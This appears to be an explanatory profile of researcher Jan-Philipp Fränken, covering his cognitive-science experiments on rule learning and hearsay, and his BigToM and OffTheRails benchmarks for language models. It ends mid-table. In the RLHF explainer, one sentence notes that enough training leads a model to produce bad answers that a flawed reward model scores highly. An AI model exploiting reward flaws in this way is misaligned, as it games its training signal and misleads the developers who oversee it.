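# Jan-Philipp Fränken: from cognitive science in Edinburgh to language model alignment at Stanford

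## Career, collaborators and background

Jan-Philipp Fränken, who also goes by Philipp, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. He trained as a psychologist and did his doctoral research on how people learn. Since 2023 he has worked mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. He has tested how well they reason about people and moral problems, and looked for ways to make them follow written principles or ask better questions.

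Fränken writes on his homepage that he currently works on post-training and reinforcement learning for Gemini, Google's family of models. Post-training is the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning is the part in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards answers that score well. He started the job in January 2025. Neil Bramley, one of his two doctoral advisers, also lists him as a DeepMind research scientist, among the former students on his university profile. The profile includes Bramley's teaching for 2026/2027, but the entry for Fränken is undated, so it is weak evidence of what he does now.

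### From Maastricht to DeepMind

Fränken completed a bachelor's degree in psychology at Maastricht University (2015–2018), advised by Henry Otgaar. He then did a master's in cognitive and decision sciences at University College London (2018–2019), working with David Lagnado's Causal Cognition Lab. In London he also belonged to a computational neuroscience and psychiatry group, where he collaborated with Dimitris Pinotsis of City, University of London, and Alan Jasanoff of MIT.

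Fränken did his doctorate in psychology at Edinburgh from September 2019 to December 2022. In his 2024 CV, he names Bramley and Chris Lucas as his advisers and lists a scholarship from the German Academic Scholarship Foundation. The working method he encountered there matters for his later papers. Bramley describes it as building computational theories of human learning, designing interactive tasks (often online games), and comparing how people and models attempt them to gain some insight into how people do it. At Edinburgh, Fränken studied how people revise a guess about a hidden rule and how they learn from one another. *Algorithms of adaptation in inductive inference* (2022), for instance, reports signs that people revise their guesses through small local changes.

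From September 2022 to January 2023, he visited Steven Piantadosi at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on concept and representation learning. The visit overlapped with the last months of his doctorate.

Fränken moved into language model research as a postdoc at Stanford, where he worked under Noah Goodman and Tobias Gerstenberg from March 2023 to November 2024. Goodman's group builds probabilistic models of human thought, language and social reasoning, and applies related ideas to language models. Gerstenberg's group studies how people judge what caused an event, what would have happened otherwise, and who is responsible.

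Five of the seven works Fränken selects for his 2025 CV date from his time at Stanford. BigToM tests how models reason about what others believe, and OffTheRails tests how they reason about moral dilemmas. The other three, Social Contract AI, STaR-GATE and SAMI, are attempts to change how a model behaves. He is first or joint first author of all five, so they are much better evidence of his own interests than the two large collaborations that followed in 2025.

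Among his fellow researchers, Fränken has worked most often with Kanishk Gandhi. Gandhi shared first authorship of BigToM with him and appears on five of the seven listed works, including every Stanford paper except STaR-GATE. Goodman is on all five Stanford papers. The 2024 CV also lists Gerstenberg on all five, but the 2025 version omits him from Social Contract AI. Rafael Rafailov worked on SAMI and one of the 2025 papers.

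### Ideas the papers rely on

Much of this work, on people and on models alike, starts from *Bayesian updating*, the standard account of how a learner should change a belief when evidence arrives. Suppose there are two bags of marbles. Three quarters of the marbles in the first are red, and one quarter of those in the second. Someone picks a bag at random, so each has a probability of one half, and draws a red marble. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis *h* after data *d*:

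P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

For the first bag, that is (0.75 × 0.5) / 0.5, or 75%. If the person puts the marble back and draws red again, the probability rises to 90%. Psychologists compare people's beliefs with the rule, because beliefs that move more or less than it prescribes can suggest what people are doing instead.

A *generative model* describes how hidden causes produce what an observer sees. Run forwards, it predicts behaviour from beliefs and wishes. Suppose a woman walks past the near café nine times in ten if she prefers the coffee at the far one, and two times in ten if she has no preference. *Inverting* the model means reasoning from her walk back to her wish. If both cases were equally likely at the start, seeing her walk past the near café raises the probability that she prefers the far one to about 82%. She might instead believe that the near café is closed, but that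 is much less likely if she looked at its "open" sign before walking on. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning about beliefs and wishes theory of mind.

To follow the papers on language models, readers need two more terms. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", since quiz questions often come in lists. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, and it will normally answer "Paris". The difference matters when researchers want to know whether their own method taught a model something, because an instruction-tuned model has already learned a good deal from its developer's training.

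Part of that teaching usually comes from *preference labels*. A person sees two answers to a question about removing a coffee stain, one with clear steps and one that wanders off into the history of detergent, and marks the first as better. That mark is the label. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers collect many thousands of labels and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people chose. A common formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted choice:

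P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a judge picks A is about 73%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model gives some bad answers high scores, and enough training will lead the language model to produce them. Collecting labels is slow and expensive, which is one motive for methods such as SAMI that try to do without them.

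A *constitution* instead states the wishes as a short list of principles that a model's answers should follow. One for a cooking assistant might read "Mention common allergens" and "Give one recipe unless the user asks for more". A developer can ask a model to revise its drafts against the list, or to judge which of two drafts fits it better, so a few sentences can replace many individual judgments. However, somebody has to write the principles, and a model may follow their wording but miss their purpose.

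Researchers often report the results of such training as a *win rate*. A judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 in these papers, compares an answer from the new model with one from a rival and picks one. If it picks the new model's answer on 130 of 200 questions, the win rate is 65%, where 50% is chance. With 200 questions, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points in either direction. The win rate also depends on the choice of rival and the judge's biases, and model judges are known to favor longer answers.

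### Meta Chain-of-Thought and Gemini 2.5

The two works from 2025 belong to a different line of research, on getting models to work through hard problems before they answer. Fränken is one of 14 co-authors of the first, which appeared in January and gives his affiliation as Stanford. He is listed twelfth, but the order is random and doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, begin with *chain-of-thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Their example is the expression (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x, evaluated at x = π, which simplifies to 1. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude available at the time never got it right when they answered at once, but "think step by step" prompts greatly improve results on problems of this sort. Writing out the steps lets the model do more computation before it answers.

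The paper's main claim is that ordinary chain-of-thought fails on harder problems because the solutions in the training data leave out how anyone found them. One example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Given a finite set of points, no three on one line, a line through one point turns clockwise until it hits another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. The question is whether the starting point and line can be chosen so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely often.

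The solution takes a few sentences. It starts with a line that splits the points roughly in half. The split stays essentially the same as the line turns. Every other point also lies on a line with that same split, and the turning line must coincide with that line when it reaches the same direction. Only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found this. Most tried standard tools such as convex hulls, which don't help here, and the first step makes little sense to anyone who doesn't already know the last. Published solutions rarely include the failed attempts.

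Xiang and colleagues write the full process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

where *q* is the question, the *s* terms are the steps of the finished solution and *a* is the answer. The *z* terms are the exploration that came before: attempts, checks, dead ends, changes of direction. They call this exploration Meta Chain-of-Thought, and they propose training models to produce it explicitly.

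Their recipe treats the exploration as search. A second model estimates how likely a half-finished solution is to turn out correct, so the system can abandon a poor attempt and return to an earlier, more promising point. The developer then writes out the whole search as one long text, including the abandoned attempts, keeps the texts that end in a verified solution, and trains a language model on them, followed by reinforcement learning. The filtering step extends an older method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), whose first author, Eric Zelikman, also worked with Fränken on SAMI.

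One reason to put the search inside one model, instead of having an outside program run it, is efficiency, since the model has access to every branch it has already tried. The authors also hoped that reinforcement learning might then lead to new ways of reasoning, though this was speculative when they wrote it.

The argument in the paper's first half relies largely on two pieces of evidence. In their own experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model, on mathematics problems. When the model gave one answer per question, its accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from about 20% to 40% during training. When the trained model had 64 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for close to 85% of the problems. The model could evidently solve many more problems than it got right on the first try. But picking out the right attempt requires an answer key, which isn't available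 when the model is in use. Taking the most common answer among the 64 attempts requires no key, and it was also more accurate than giving a single answer. The researchers call the study preliminary.

The other evidence comes from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, o1 wrote about as much as human solvers on the easiest problems and far more on the hard ones, where its lead over other models also grew. The authors take this as a sign that o1 was searching as it wrote. The pattern is consistent with search, but the extra length could also come from repetition, and the authors note that advanced reasoning models often repeat steps with the same meaning.

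By the time of the second work, Fränken had started working on a product that included reasoning of this general kind. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes Google's models of that year as "thinking" models, trained with reinforcement learning to use extra computation before they respond. The network can run tens of thousands of times before the reply begins, and users can set a limit.

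*Gemini 2.5* briefly describes three stages of post-training: training on example responses, building reward models, and reinforcement learning. The team used the model itself to help control quality at these stages, and gave reinforcement learning more computing power than before. Some rewards came from answers that a program can verify, and others from a model acting as judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. The team credits the gains to a combination of better data, more computation, improved algorithms and wider capabilities, so readers can't tell from the report how much each contributed.

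It is even harder to tell what any one person contributed to Gemini. More than 3,000 people worked on it, and "Philipp Fränken" appears in a list of contributors that is again in random order. The list also includes a Noah Goodman, presumably Fränken's former adviser at Stanford.

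## Experiments on how people revise rules and learn from others

At Edinburgh, Fränken studied two difficulties that any learner faces. There are far more possible explanations for what people see than they could ever check, and much of what they believe comes from others, who may have heard it from one another. The two main studies deal with guesses about a hidden rule and with hearsay.

### Revising a guess about a hidden rule

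In *Algorithms of adaptation in inductive inference*, Fränken, Nikolaos Theodoropoulos and Neil Bramley asked people to work out the rule governing a simulated environment. Participants ran small tests, judged which new cases would follow the rule, and then stated what they thought the rule was. They then got more evidence and could revise their answers. In the first experiment they gathered this evidence themselves, while in the second they watched evidence that someone else had gathered.

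The published abstract of *Algorithms of adaptation in inductive inference* lists only these two experiments. Another version on the website of Bramley's lab includes a third, in which participants saw another learner's judgments about new cases instead of evidence.

Participants took account of the new evidence, but their second guesses kept peculiar details of their first ones. An ideal Bayesian reasoner's final beliefs would not depend on what she had guessed halfway through. People who choose their own tests may choose ones that suit their first guess, which could produce this pattern by itself. This is less of a concern in the second experiment, where someone else chose the new tests.

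Fränken and his colleagues explain the pattern by *local search*, in which people make small changes to their current rule and keep the changes that help. In an invented example, a machine lights up for some sets of blocks but not for others. After three results, a learner guesses that the machine needs at least one red block, and then sees a fourth result.

| Blocks on the machine | Does it light up? |
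|---|---|
| Small red, large blue | Yes |
| Small blue | No |
| Large red | Yes |
| Small red, small blue (new) | No |

The search could then go like this:

1. The learner checks "at least one block is red" against the table. It fits three of the four results.
2. She changes one part of the rule at random and leaves the rest alone. "Red" becomes "blue", and the new rule fits only one result.
3. She compares the two. If she allows a 10% chance that any single result is misleading, the old rule gives the four results a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.073. The new one gives them 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0009. She switches with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, about 1%, so she almost certainly keeps the old rule.
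4. She tries another change, from "red" to "large". "At least one block is large" fits all four results and gives them a probability of about 0.66. That is higher than before, so she adopts it.

This is a simple form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a standard statistical method for exploring a set of possibilities too big to list. The sums assume that the rules were equally plausible initially. If the search runs long enough, it visits each rule about as often as it should under Bayes' rule, wherever it started. If it stops after a few steps, the learner is still close to her first guess. "There are at least as many large blocks as small ones" also fits the whole table, but it is several changes away from that guess, so she will probably never consider it.

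In other accounts of rule learning, learners are not pulled towards their first guess in this way. Many models repeatedly draw candidate rules from an infinite set and compare how well each fits the evidence, as Bramley, Rothe and colleagues observe in *Grounding compositional hypothesis generation in specific instances* (2018). Another account is named after *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, a 2014 paper by Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues. In this account, a learner tends to keep her current rule while it fits the evidence. When it fails, she draws a replacement from all the possibilities, including rules that look nothing like it.

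Fränken, Theodoropoulos and Bramley found that a version of local search with especially small steps captured people's revisions better than their other versions, simple baselines, an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and Win-Stay, Lose-Sample. They call the result suggestive, which seems right because a model can predict the guesses people end up with even if people reach them in some other way.

In *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later made a much broader claim for the idea, comparing it to biological evolution, where random variation supplies candidates and selection keeps the ones that work. They object that Bayesian accounts treat all the hypotheses as already there for evidence to sort, and don't explain where new ones come from. Small changes are also safer, because the further a random change takes someone from a theory that works, the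 more likely it is to make things worse. On this view, anchoring is a side effect of the only practical way to find good ideas, and confirmation bias may have the same origin. The argument is theoretical, and most of it goes well beyond what the rule experiments tested.

### Evidence and hearsay on two planets

Participants in the second rule experiment could see the other person's evidence, but in everyday life people often hear only the conclusion. Two colleagues' recommendations of a coffee shop are weaker evidence than they seem if one colleague has never been there and is repeating the other. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) tested whether people take such repetition into account.

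Participants imagine that they have crashed on one of two planets. On Planet Red two thirds of the fish are red and one third are blue, and on Planet Blue it is the other way round. Over ten rounds, each person sometimes catches a fish and sometimes nothing. They also see how two other players rated the planet in earlier rounds, on a seven-point scale from "highly confident blue" to "highly confident red", but never see those players' fish. Each round pays a bonus of 15 pence if the person's rating leans towards the planet that the whole group's catch supports.

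The researchers compared three models of how player A might use the ratings from players B and C. All three represent A's belief about the proportion of red fish as a *beta distribution*, a curve with two parameters. It starts flat, at Beta(1,1), and each fish adds one to a parameter:

red fish: Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + 1, β)

blue fish: Beta(α, β) → Beta(α, β + 1)

The mean is α / (α + β), so seeing one red fish raises it from 0.5 to 0.67. To turn a belief into a rating, the models divide the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and calculate how much of the area under the curve falls in each.

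A *Level-0* learner ignores the other players and counts only her own fish. A *Level-1*, or naïve, learner also infers from each rating which fish that player probably caught. If B had no evidence before and now says "slightly blue", the learner might put the chance that B caught a blue fish at 95% and add nearly a whole blue fish to her count. But she treats B and C as if neither could see the other's ratings. A *Level-2* learner first takes into account which players can see each other's ratings.

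Suppose A has caught nothing, B reports a red fish, and C only repeats B.

| Learner | Fish counted | A's belief | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 | None | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 |
| Level-1 | Two red | Beta(3,1) | 0.75 |
| Level-2 | One red | Beta(2,1) | 0.67 |

The naïve learner has counted the same fish twice. The beta distribution is a simplification, because participants know that the proportion is either one third or two thirds. If they applied Bayes' rule to those two options, one red fish would make Planet Red 67% likely and two would make it 80% likely, so double counting would inflate the learner's confidence slightly more than it does with the beta distribution.

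Correcting for hearsay can also mean giving a source more weight. Suppose B leans blue, and C, who can see this, ends up neutral. C has most likely caught a red fish, which offset the influence of B's rating. A naïve learner treats C's neutral rating as no evidence either way. If A has also caught a red fish, a Level-2 learner counts two red and one blue, for a mean of 0.6, while the naïve learner stays at 0.5.

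### Results from the three experiments

In the first experiment, 146 people each played with two simulated partners, B and C. Everyone saw the same ratings, with B leaning blue and C leaning red. The researchers told one group that C could see B's ratings, told another that B could see C's, and told the third nothing. If C had seen B's ratings and still leaned red, C must have had strong evidence, so the first group should have favoured Planet Red. Only 34% did so at the end, but the group's ratings over the ten rounds were significantly redder on average than those of either other group.

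The second and third experiments used real people in all three roles, with 42 groups of three in the second and 43 in the third. A caught a red fish in round two, B caught a blue one in round three and C caught a red one in round seven. In half the groups C could see B's ratings, and in the other half B and C were independent. Participants knew the arrangement in the second experiment and had to work it out in the third.

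For each person in the role of A, the researchers tested which model best predicted ratings that weren't used to fit the models. Because people often repeat their last answer, each model also had a "sticky" version that mixed its prediction with a repeat of the previous rating. The seventh and final model guessed at random.

| Experiment and condition | People in role A | Best fit: sticky Level-1 | Best fit: sticky Level-2 |
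|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all three groups | 146 | 48% | 24% |
| 2, C sees B | 21 | 62% | 10% |
| 3, B and C independent | 22 | 41% | 23% |
| 3, C sees B | 21 | 29% | 29% |

In the second experiment, both models predict the same ratings for the independent groups because there is no repetition to correct for, so those groups can't be used to tell the models apart.

Naïve learning is clearly the most common pattern in the first two experiments, but the third gives it much less support. When C could see B, the two models tied at about six people each, although Fränken and colleagues still count the experiment as evidence for naïve learning. They had predicted a naïve result, but they did not preregister the experiments, and they added the sticky models after collecting the data.

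They also argue that naïve learning is "surprisingly robust". A Level-2 learner assumes that her partners reason well too, but real partners often don't, so she can infer evidence from their ratings that doesn't exist. In the third experiment, when C could see B, the Level-2 model's estimates leaned slightly towards Planet Blue on average, although the group had caught two red fish and one blue. The people in A's position leaned slightly towards red.

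That explanation is plausible, but the people didn't do especially well either. Fränken and colleagues write that most people in role A ended up favouring the right planet, but their percentages work out at 22 of 42 in the second experiment and 20 of 43 in the third, just under half overall. The average ratings were on the correct side of neutral in all four conditions, but always by less than half a point on the seven-point scale. So the experiments give good reason to doubt that the Level-2 strategy works among real people, but much weaker evidence that the naïve strategy works well.

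### Why earlier studies found more careful learners

Earlier experiments had suggested that people do take shared sources into account. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, told participants that someone had filled a bag from one of two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. Three informants said it was the mostly red urn, and participants then saw a blue ball. Participants sided with the informants less when all three had looked at the same ball than when each had seen a different one.

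Fränken reached a similar conclusion in his first year at Edinburgh. In *Belief revision in a micro-social network* (Fränken, Theodoropoulos and colleagues, 2020), participants played a political consultant choosing between two candidates. They saw some test results, gave an opinion, said how certain they were, and then read the opinions of three local voters. These opinions were the same each time, but the voters had formed them independently, one after another, or from the same event. The 74 people in the analysis changed their beliefs less when the voters had not formed their opinions independently.

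Fränken and his co-authors attribute the conflict to the difference between groups and individuals. Their own first experiment also produced a significant group effect in the direction that careful reasoning predicts, but when they fitted models to each person, only a minority accounted for it. The same shift in a group's average can occur when everyone corrects a little or when a quarter of them correct a lot.

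The older results also support careful reasoning less than they first appear to. In the urn studies, the case closest to "C sees B" is the one where informants see different balls but hear one another's answers. Whalen and colleagues found no significant difference between that case and full independence in their first two experiments, with 123 and 401 people. They found a difference only in the third, with 124 people, which they had redesigned to make the predicted difference much larger. In that experiment, the last informant disagreed with the other two, and each urn held one special ball that would reveal the answer to whoever drew it.

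The consultant study has a similar weakness. When the voters formed their opinions in turn, the last one already had the others' information and was close to neutral. A Bayesian reasoner should have finished with an average belief of about 0.53, where 0.5 is neutral. Participants finished at 0.65, almost the same as the 0.67 they reached when the voters were independent. The effect that Fränken and colleagues reported in 2020 came from one of their four measures, which tracked how far the whole belief moved, including its certainty. Adding the voters' relationship to the model did not significantly improve its fit on the other three.

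In *Know your network*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2021) asked people to work out who was listening to whom in a simulated group. Most could, except when the influence ran in a circle, but their judgments about the world still fitted the naïve model. People can apparently notice that one source is copying another but fail to account for it in their judgments. There was a similar hint in the third fishing experiment, where 60% of participants reported a link from B to C when there was one and 31% did when there wasn't.

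### From the fishing task to everyday learning

The advantage of such a small task is that the researchers know every fish that anyone caught, so they can work out the right answer and how far each person was from it. With a real rumour, usually nobody knows how much independent evidence there was at the start.

But that control makes the results hard to generalise. Every group of three played with the same fish in the same order, and another sequence might reward careful reasoning more. The players were strangers with no reputations, whereas people usually have some idea which of their friends repeat gossip. Each player's bonus also depended on their own ratings, so nobody had a reason to help the others understand them. Fränken and colleagues suggest that shared rewards might lead people to think harder about what their partners know.

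The experiments also can't show what naïve learning does to a large network. Fränken and a co-author had studied that question in simulations published in 2021. They passed a message once through 1,000 artificial users, who judged a source's credibility by how many of their own contacts agreed with it. Clusters of like-minded users formed unless each user was connected to about 15–20% of the network, which is impossible on a large social media site. When users judged credibility at random, no clusters appeared. The effect was small when averaged over all the settings, with 51.5% of a user's contacts sharing their view, compared with 49.8% when judgments were random. The researchers also chose how the simulated users treated their sources, so the simulations can't show how real people treat theirs, which the fishing task was meant to find out.

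Conversation may be the most important thing missing from the task. C can only move a rating towards red or blue, whereas a friend who recommends a coffee shop can add that she hasn't been there herself.

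## Tests of social and moral reasoning in people and language models

In the Edinburgh fishing task, players had to work out what someone else had seen from what that person reported. At Stanford, Fränken and Kanishk Gandhi studied whether language models can make this kind of inference. The tests available in 2023 were poorly suited to the question. Psychologists had written only a few careful tests, and models had probably been trained on versions of them. Crowd workers had written tens of thousands more, but many were ambiguous. The Stanford team used the same method to build two new sets of test items, BigToM for beliefs and OffTheRails for moral dilemmas.

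### Causal templates and the story of Noor

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, set out the method in three steps:

1. The researchers draw a *causal template*, a diagram of what causes what. In BigToM, what a person sees shapes what she believes, and her beliefs and desires shape what she does.
2. A language model fills each slot in the diagram with one sentence. For BigToM, GPT-4 did this after reading three examples.
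3. The researchers combine selected sentences into stories. By changing or leaving out a sentence, they control what the reader has to infer.

In one story, a customer orders an oat milk cappuccino, and a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk to make it. While she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the *true-belief* version, Noor sees the swap, so she should believe that the pitcher contains almond milk. In the *false-belief* version, she doesn't see it, so she should still believe that the pitcher contains oat milk. The two versions differ by a single sentence.

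The template allows three kinds of question. *Forward belief* goes from what Noor saw to what she believes. *Forward action* goes from what she saw to what she will do, so the reader has to work out her belief on the way. *Backward belief* goes from what she does to what she believes, and the reader doesn't learn whether she saw the swap. As probabilities, the three are:

forward belief: P(belief | sight)

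forward action: Σ over beliefs of P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | sight)

backward belief: P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × Σ over sights of P(belief | sight) × P(sight)

The third, Bayes' rule, is the hardest because the answer depends on guesses about how people behave. Suppose Noor had an even chance of seeing the swap, and she then serves the drink. If 95% of baristas who think the milk is right would serve it, and only 5% of those who know it is wrong would, she is 95% likely to believe that it is oat milk. If 40% of those who know would serve it anyway, perhaps because there is a queue, the probability drops to 70%.

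GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, each of which produces 25 conditions, giving 5,000 items. Twenty-four of the conditions combine the three kinds of question with three yes-or-no choices: whether the character notices the event, whether the story states her initial belief outright, and whether the event matters (a musician starting to play, for example, is irrelevant). In the last condition, the only question is what she believed at the start.

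Gandhi and Fränken's team had 200 people rate how understandable, coherent and unambiguous the stories were. BigToM items scored 1.15 points higher on average than items from SocialIQa, a large crowd-written set, and 0.26 points higher than items by psychologists and other researchers. However, the only BigToM items these people rated were forward-belief items, the easiest kind. Two team members checked 100 templates in all 25 conditions. One judged that 92% followed the intended structure, and the other judged that 96% did.

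Some backward-belief items are clearly confusing. In one example from the paper, a teacher called Azola expects a parcel containing a book. The wind blows it off her doorstep, and a neighbour puts a different parcel there, with a scarf inside. Azola then "retrieves the original package with the book", but the correct answer is supposedly that she believes the package contains a scarf.

### GPT-4's scores and the human comparison

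A model that ignores the swap will answer "oat milk" to both versions of Noor's story and get the false-belief one right by accident. Gandhi and colleagues therefore count a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. Someone who guesses at random gets both right 25% of the time. These are GPT-4's results from 2023, with no worked example in the prompt and no statement of the character's initial belief:

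| Question | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Forward action | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| Backward belief | 86% | 53% | 40% |

The other models did much worse on the forward questions. GPT-3.5, for example, got both versions right for 17% of the forward-action stories. Most of these models did worse when the story stated the character's initial belief. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, fell from 82% to 27% on the true-belief versions of the forward-belief stories, because it kept answering with the initial belief even after the character had seen the change.

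On backward belief, GPT-4 had almost no lead. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 39% and Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 40%, the same as GPT-4.

People also found backward belief difficult. When the stories stated the initial belief, 20 people got 82% right on true-belief versions and 72% on false-belief ones. GPT-4 scored 62% and 77% on the same stories, much worse than people on true beliefs and slightly better on false ones. It again got both versions right 40% of the time. The paper reports no joint score for people, but if the same people had answered both versions with that accuracy, they would have got both right at least 54% of the time.

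The people had also seen an example first. When GPT-4 was given one, its joint score rose to 49%, or to 65% if the example included the reasoning. The authors warn that a model can reach the higher score largely by copying the example's pattern.

They conclude that GPT-4's inferences follow a human-like pattern but are less reliable. The results on the forward questions support this well. The evidence is weaker for backward belief, because the human sample was small and some items have doubtful answers.

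### When a model writes its own test

GPT-4 wrote the stories and then took the test, which seems circular. A model may do unusually well on its own stories, or be unable to write any that are too hard for it.

The researchers reply that writing and answering require different abilities. GPT-4 wrote each sentence with the relevant facts in front of it, including what the character would do if she noticed the event. The researchers then chose which sentences to put in the story, and that choice determined the correct answers. When GPT-4 took the test, it had to infer whatever they had left out, and it often couldn't.

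They also had Claude 2 fill in 30 templates, which produced 750 items, and gave both models both sets:

| Model | Items by GPT-4 | Items by Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| Claude 2 | 70.8% | 67.5% |

Neither model seems to benefit from having written the items. GPT-4 did equally well on both sets, and Claude 2 did slightly worse on the set it wrote. This is good evidence against a large advantage, although 30 templates are too few to rule out a small one. This comparison can't show whether both models avoid the same kinds of difficult story, since language models wrote both sets from the same template.

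### Moral dilemmas in OffTheRails

For their second benchmark, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, applied the same three steps to moral dilemmas. They varied three factors that psychologists had found to affect moral judgment:

- **Means or side effect.** The harm either helps to bring about the good outcome or merely comes with it.
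- **Evitable or inevitable.** The harm depends on what the person does, or it would happen anyway.
- **Act or omission.** The person causes the harm, or fails to prevent it.

The three factors give eight versions of each of the 50 scenarios, or 400 items. In one scenario, an architect, also named Noor, can renovate a park, which would keep residents from using it for a while. In the inevitable version, a city order would close the park anyway. In the omission version, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor doesn't stop her.

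These dilemmas have no answer key, so the researchers compared the models' judgments with people's, using only 10 of the scenarios. In the first experiment, 80 people rated how good or bad the outcomes were, to check that mild harms came with mild benefits and severe harms with large ones. In the second, 100 people read the mild versions and rated whether the action was permissible and whether the person intended the harm. GPT-4 answered the same items 20 times each, and Claude 2.1 answered them five times each.

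The table shows differences in people's average ratings, with 95% credible intervals. Under the statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference. For the two language models, the paper plots average ratings in each condition but doesn't tabulate the differences, so the last column only describes the pattern.

| Comparison | People: permissible | People: intended | GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 |
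|---|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) | Means less permissible, more intended |
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) | Evitable less permissible, more intended |
| Act minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) | No clear effect on permissibility |

In their text, Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of act versus omission. This is correct for intention but not for permissibility, where the interval in their table excludes zero. People judged acts slightly more permissible than omissions, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. By the standard they applied to the other two factors, this effect is small but credible.

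The researchers acknowledge that all the effects were rather weak and suggest two reasons. An omission here meant failing to stop another person, and people may judge that differently from failing to stop a runaway trolley. Readers could also assume that if Noor didn't renovate the park, someone else would.

The stories may be another reason. GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell means from side effects when it wrote both together, so the researchers generated them separately and supervised that stage. Even so, the harm in the "means" version of the park story includes the residents' disappointment, which looks much more like a side effect because it does nothing to improve the park.

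Both models' ratings correlated positively with people's, though less strongly for intention than for permissibility. When rating intention, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. OffTheRails therefore shows that two models from 2023 shared some broad tendencies with people on 80 items. The models' moral judgments could still be poor, because people's average ratings aren't a standard of what is right.

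### How later researchers used BigToM

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Noor's story and others from BigToM to Mistral-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, and trained simple classifiers on its internal activity. The classifiers could predict which milk was really in the pitcher using activity from many parts of the network. They could also predict what Noor believed, with over 80% accuracy, using activity from a smaller group of those parts in the middle layers.

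The researchers then shifted the activity in the direction associated with false statements that the character believes. This raised Mistral's joint score on forward belief from 31% to 58%, while a shift in a random direction raised it only to 32%. So the information in those layers affects the answers, at least in this model.

The main criticism of BigToM is that it contains incoherent stories and wrong answers, which Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. They sampled 600 items, had 510 people answer them again, and kept only the 249 (about 42%) with more than 90% agreement.

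The other 58% were not necessarily wrong, because the threshold also removes items on which sensible people disagree, and the original human scores suggest that many backward-belief items are like that. But the result is still much less favourable than the original estimate of errors in about 3% of the tests.

On the 249 items that remained, GPT-4o scored 98% and several early reasoning models scored between 95% and 99%. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 40% on backward belief, because they cover all kinds of question and exclude the ambiguous items. But models had nearly solved the cleaned-up benchmark by early 2025, which is why Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left BigToM out of their experiments in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*.

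### Newer models on theory of mind

Recent models pass most of the classic tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave psychologists' tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini, which got close to perfect scores. But none of the models fully solved two altered tasks. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and someone moves it onto a suitcase while he is away. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although he would see the flower as soon as he walked in.

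The other altered task involved transparent containers, which had already caused errors in 2023. Gandhi and his co-authors argued then that such errors come from misjudging what a person can see rather than from inferring the wrong beliefs from it. When they added a line saying the character could see through the container, GPT-4 answered correctly. De Haan and his co-authors similarly suggest that the models fail to picture the scene.

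Kim's team found a related problem on a reworded version of another benchmark, ToMi. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the easier true-belief ones. Reporting only the false-belief score would have hidden this problem, which is a good argument for BigToM's joint rule.

Longer stories remained difficult for models released in 2025. Yi, Zhu and their co-authors tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three harder benchmarks, first by itself and then with a program that kept track of where everything was and what each character had seen or heard:

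| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With the tracking program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA (searching a home) | 69% | 91% | 83% |
| MuMa-ToM (several people acting and talking) | 59% | 89% | 94% |
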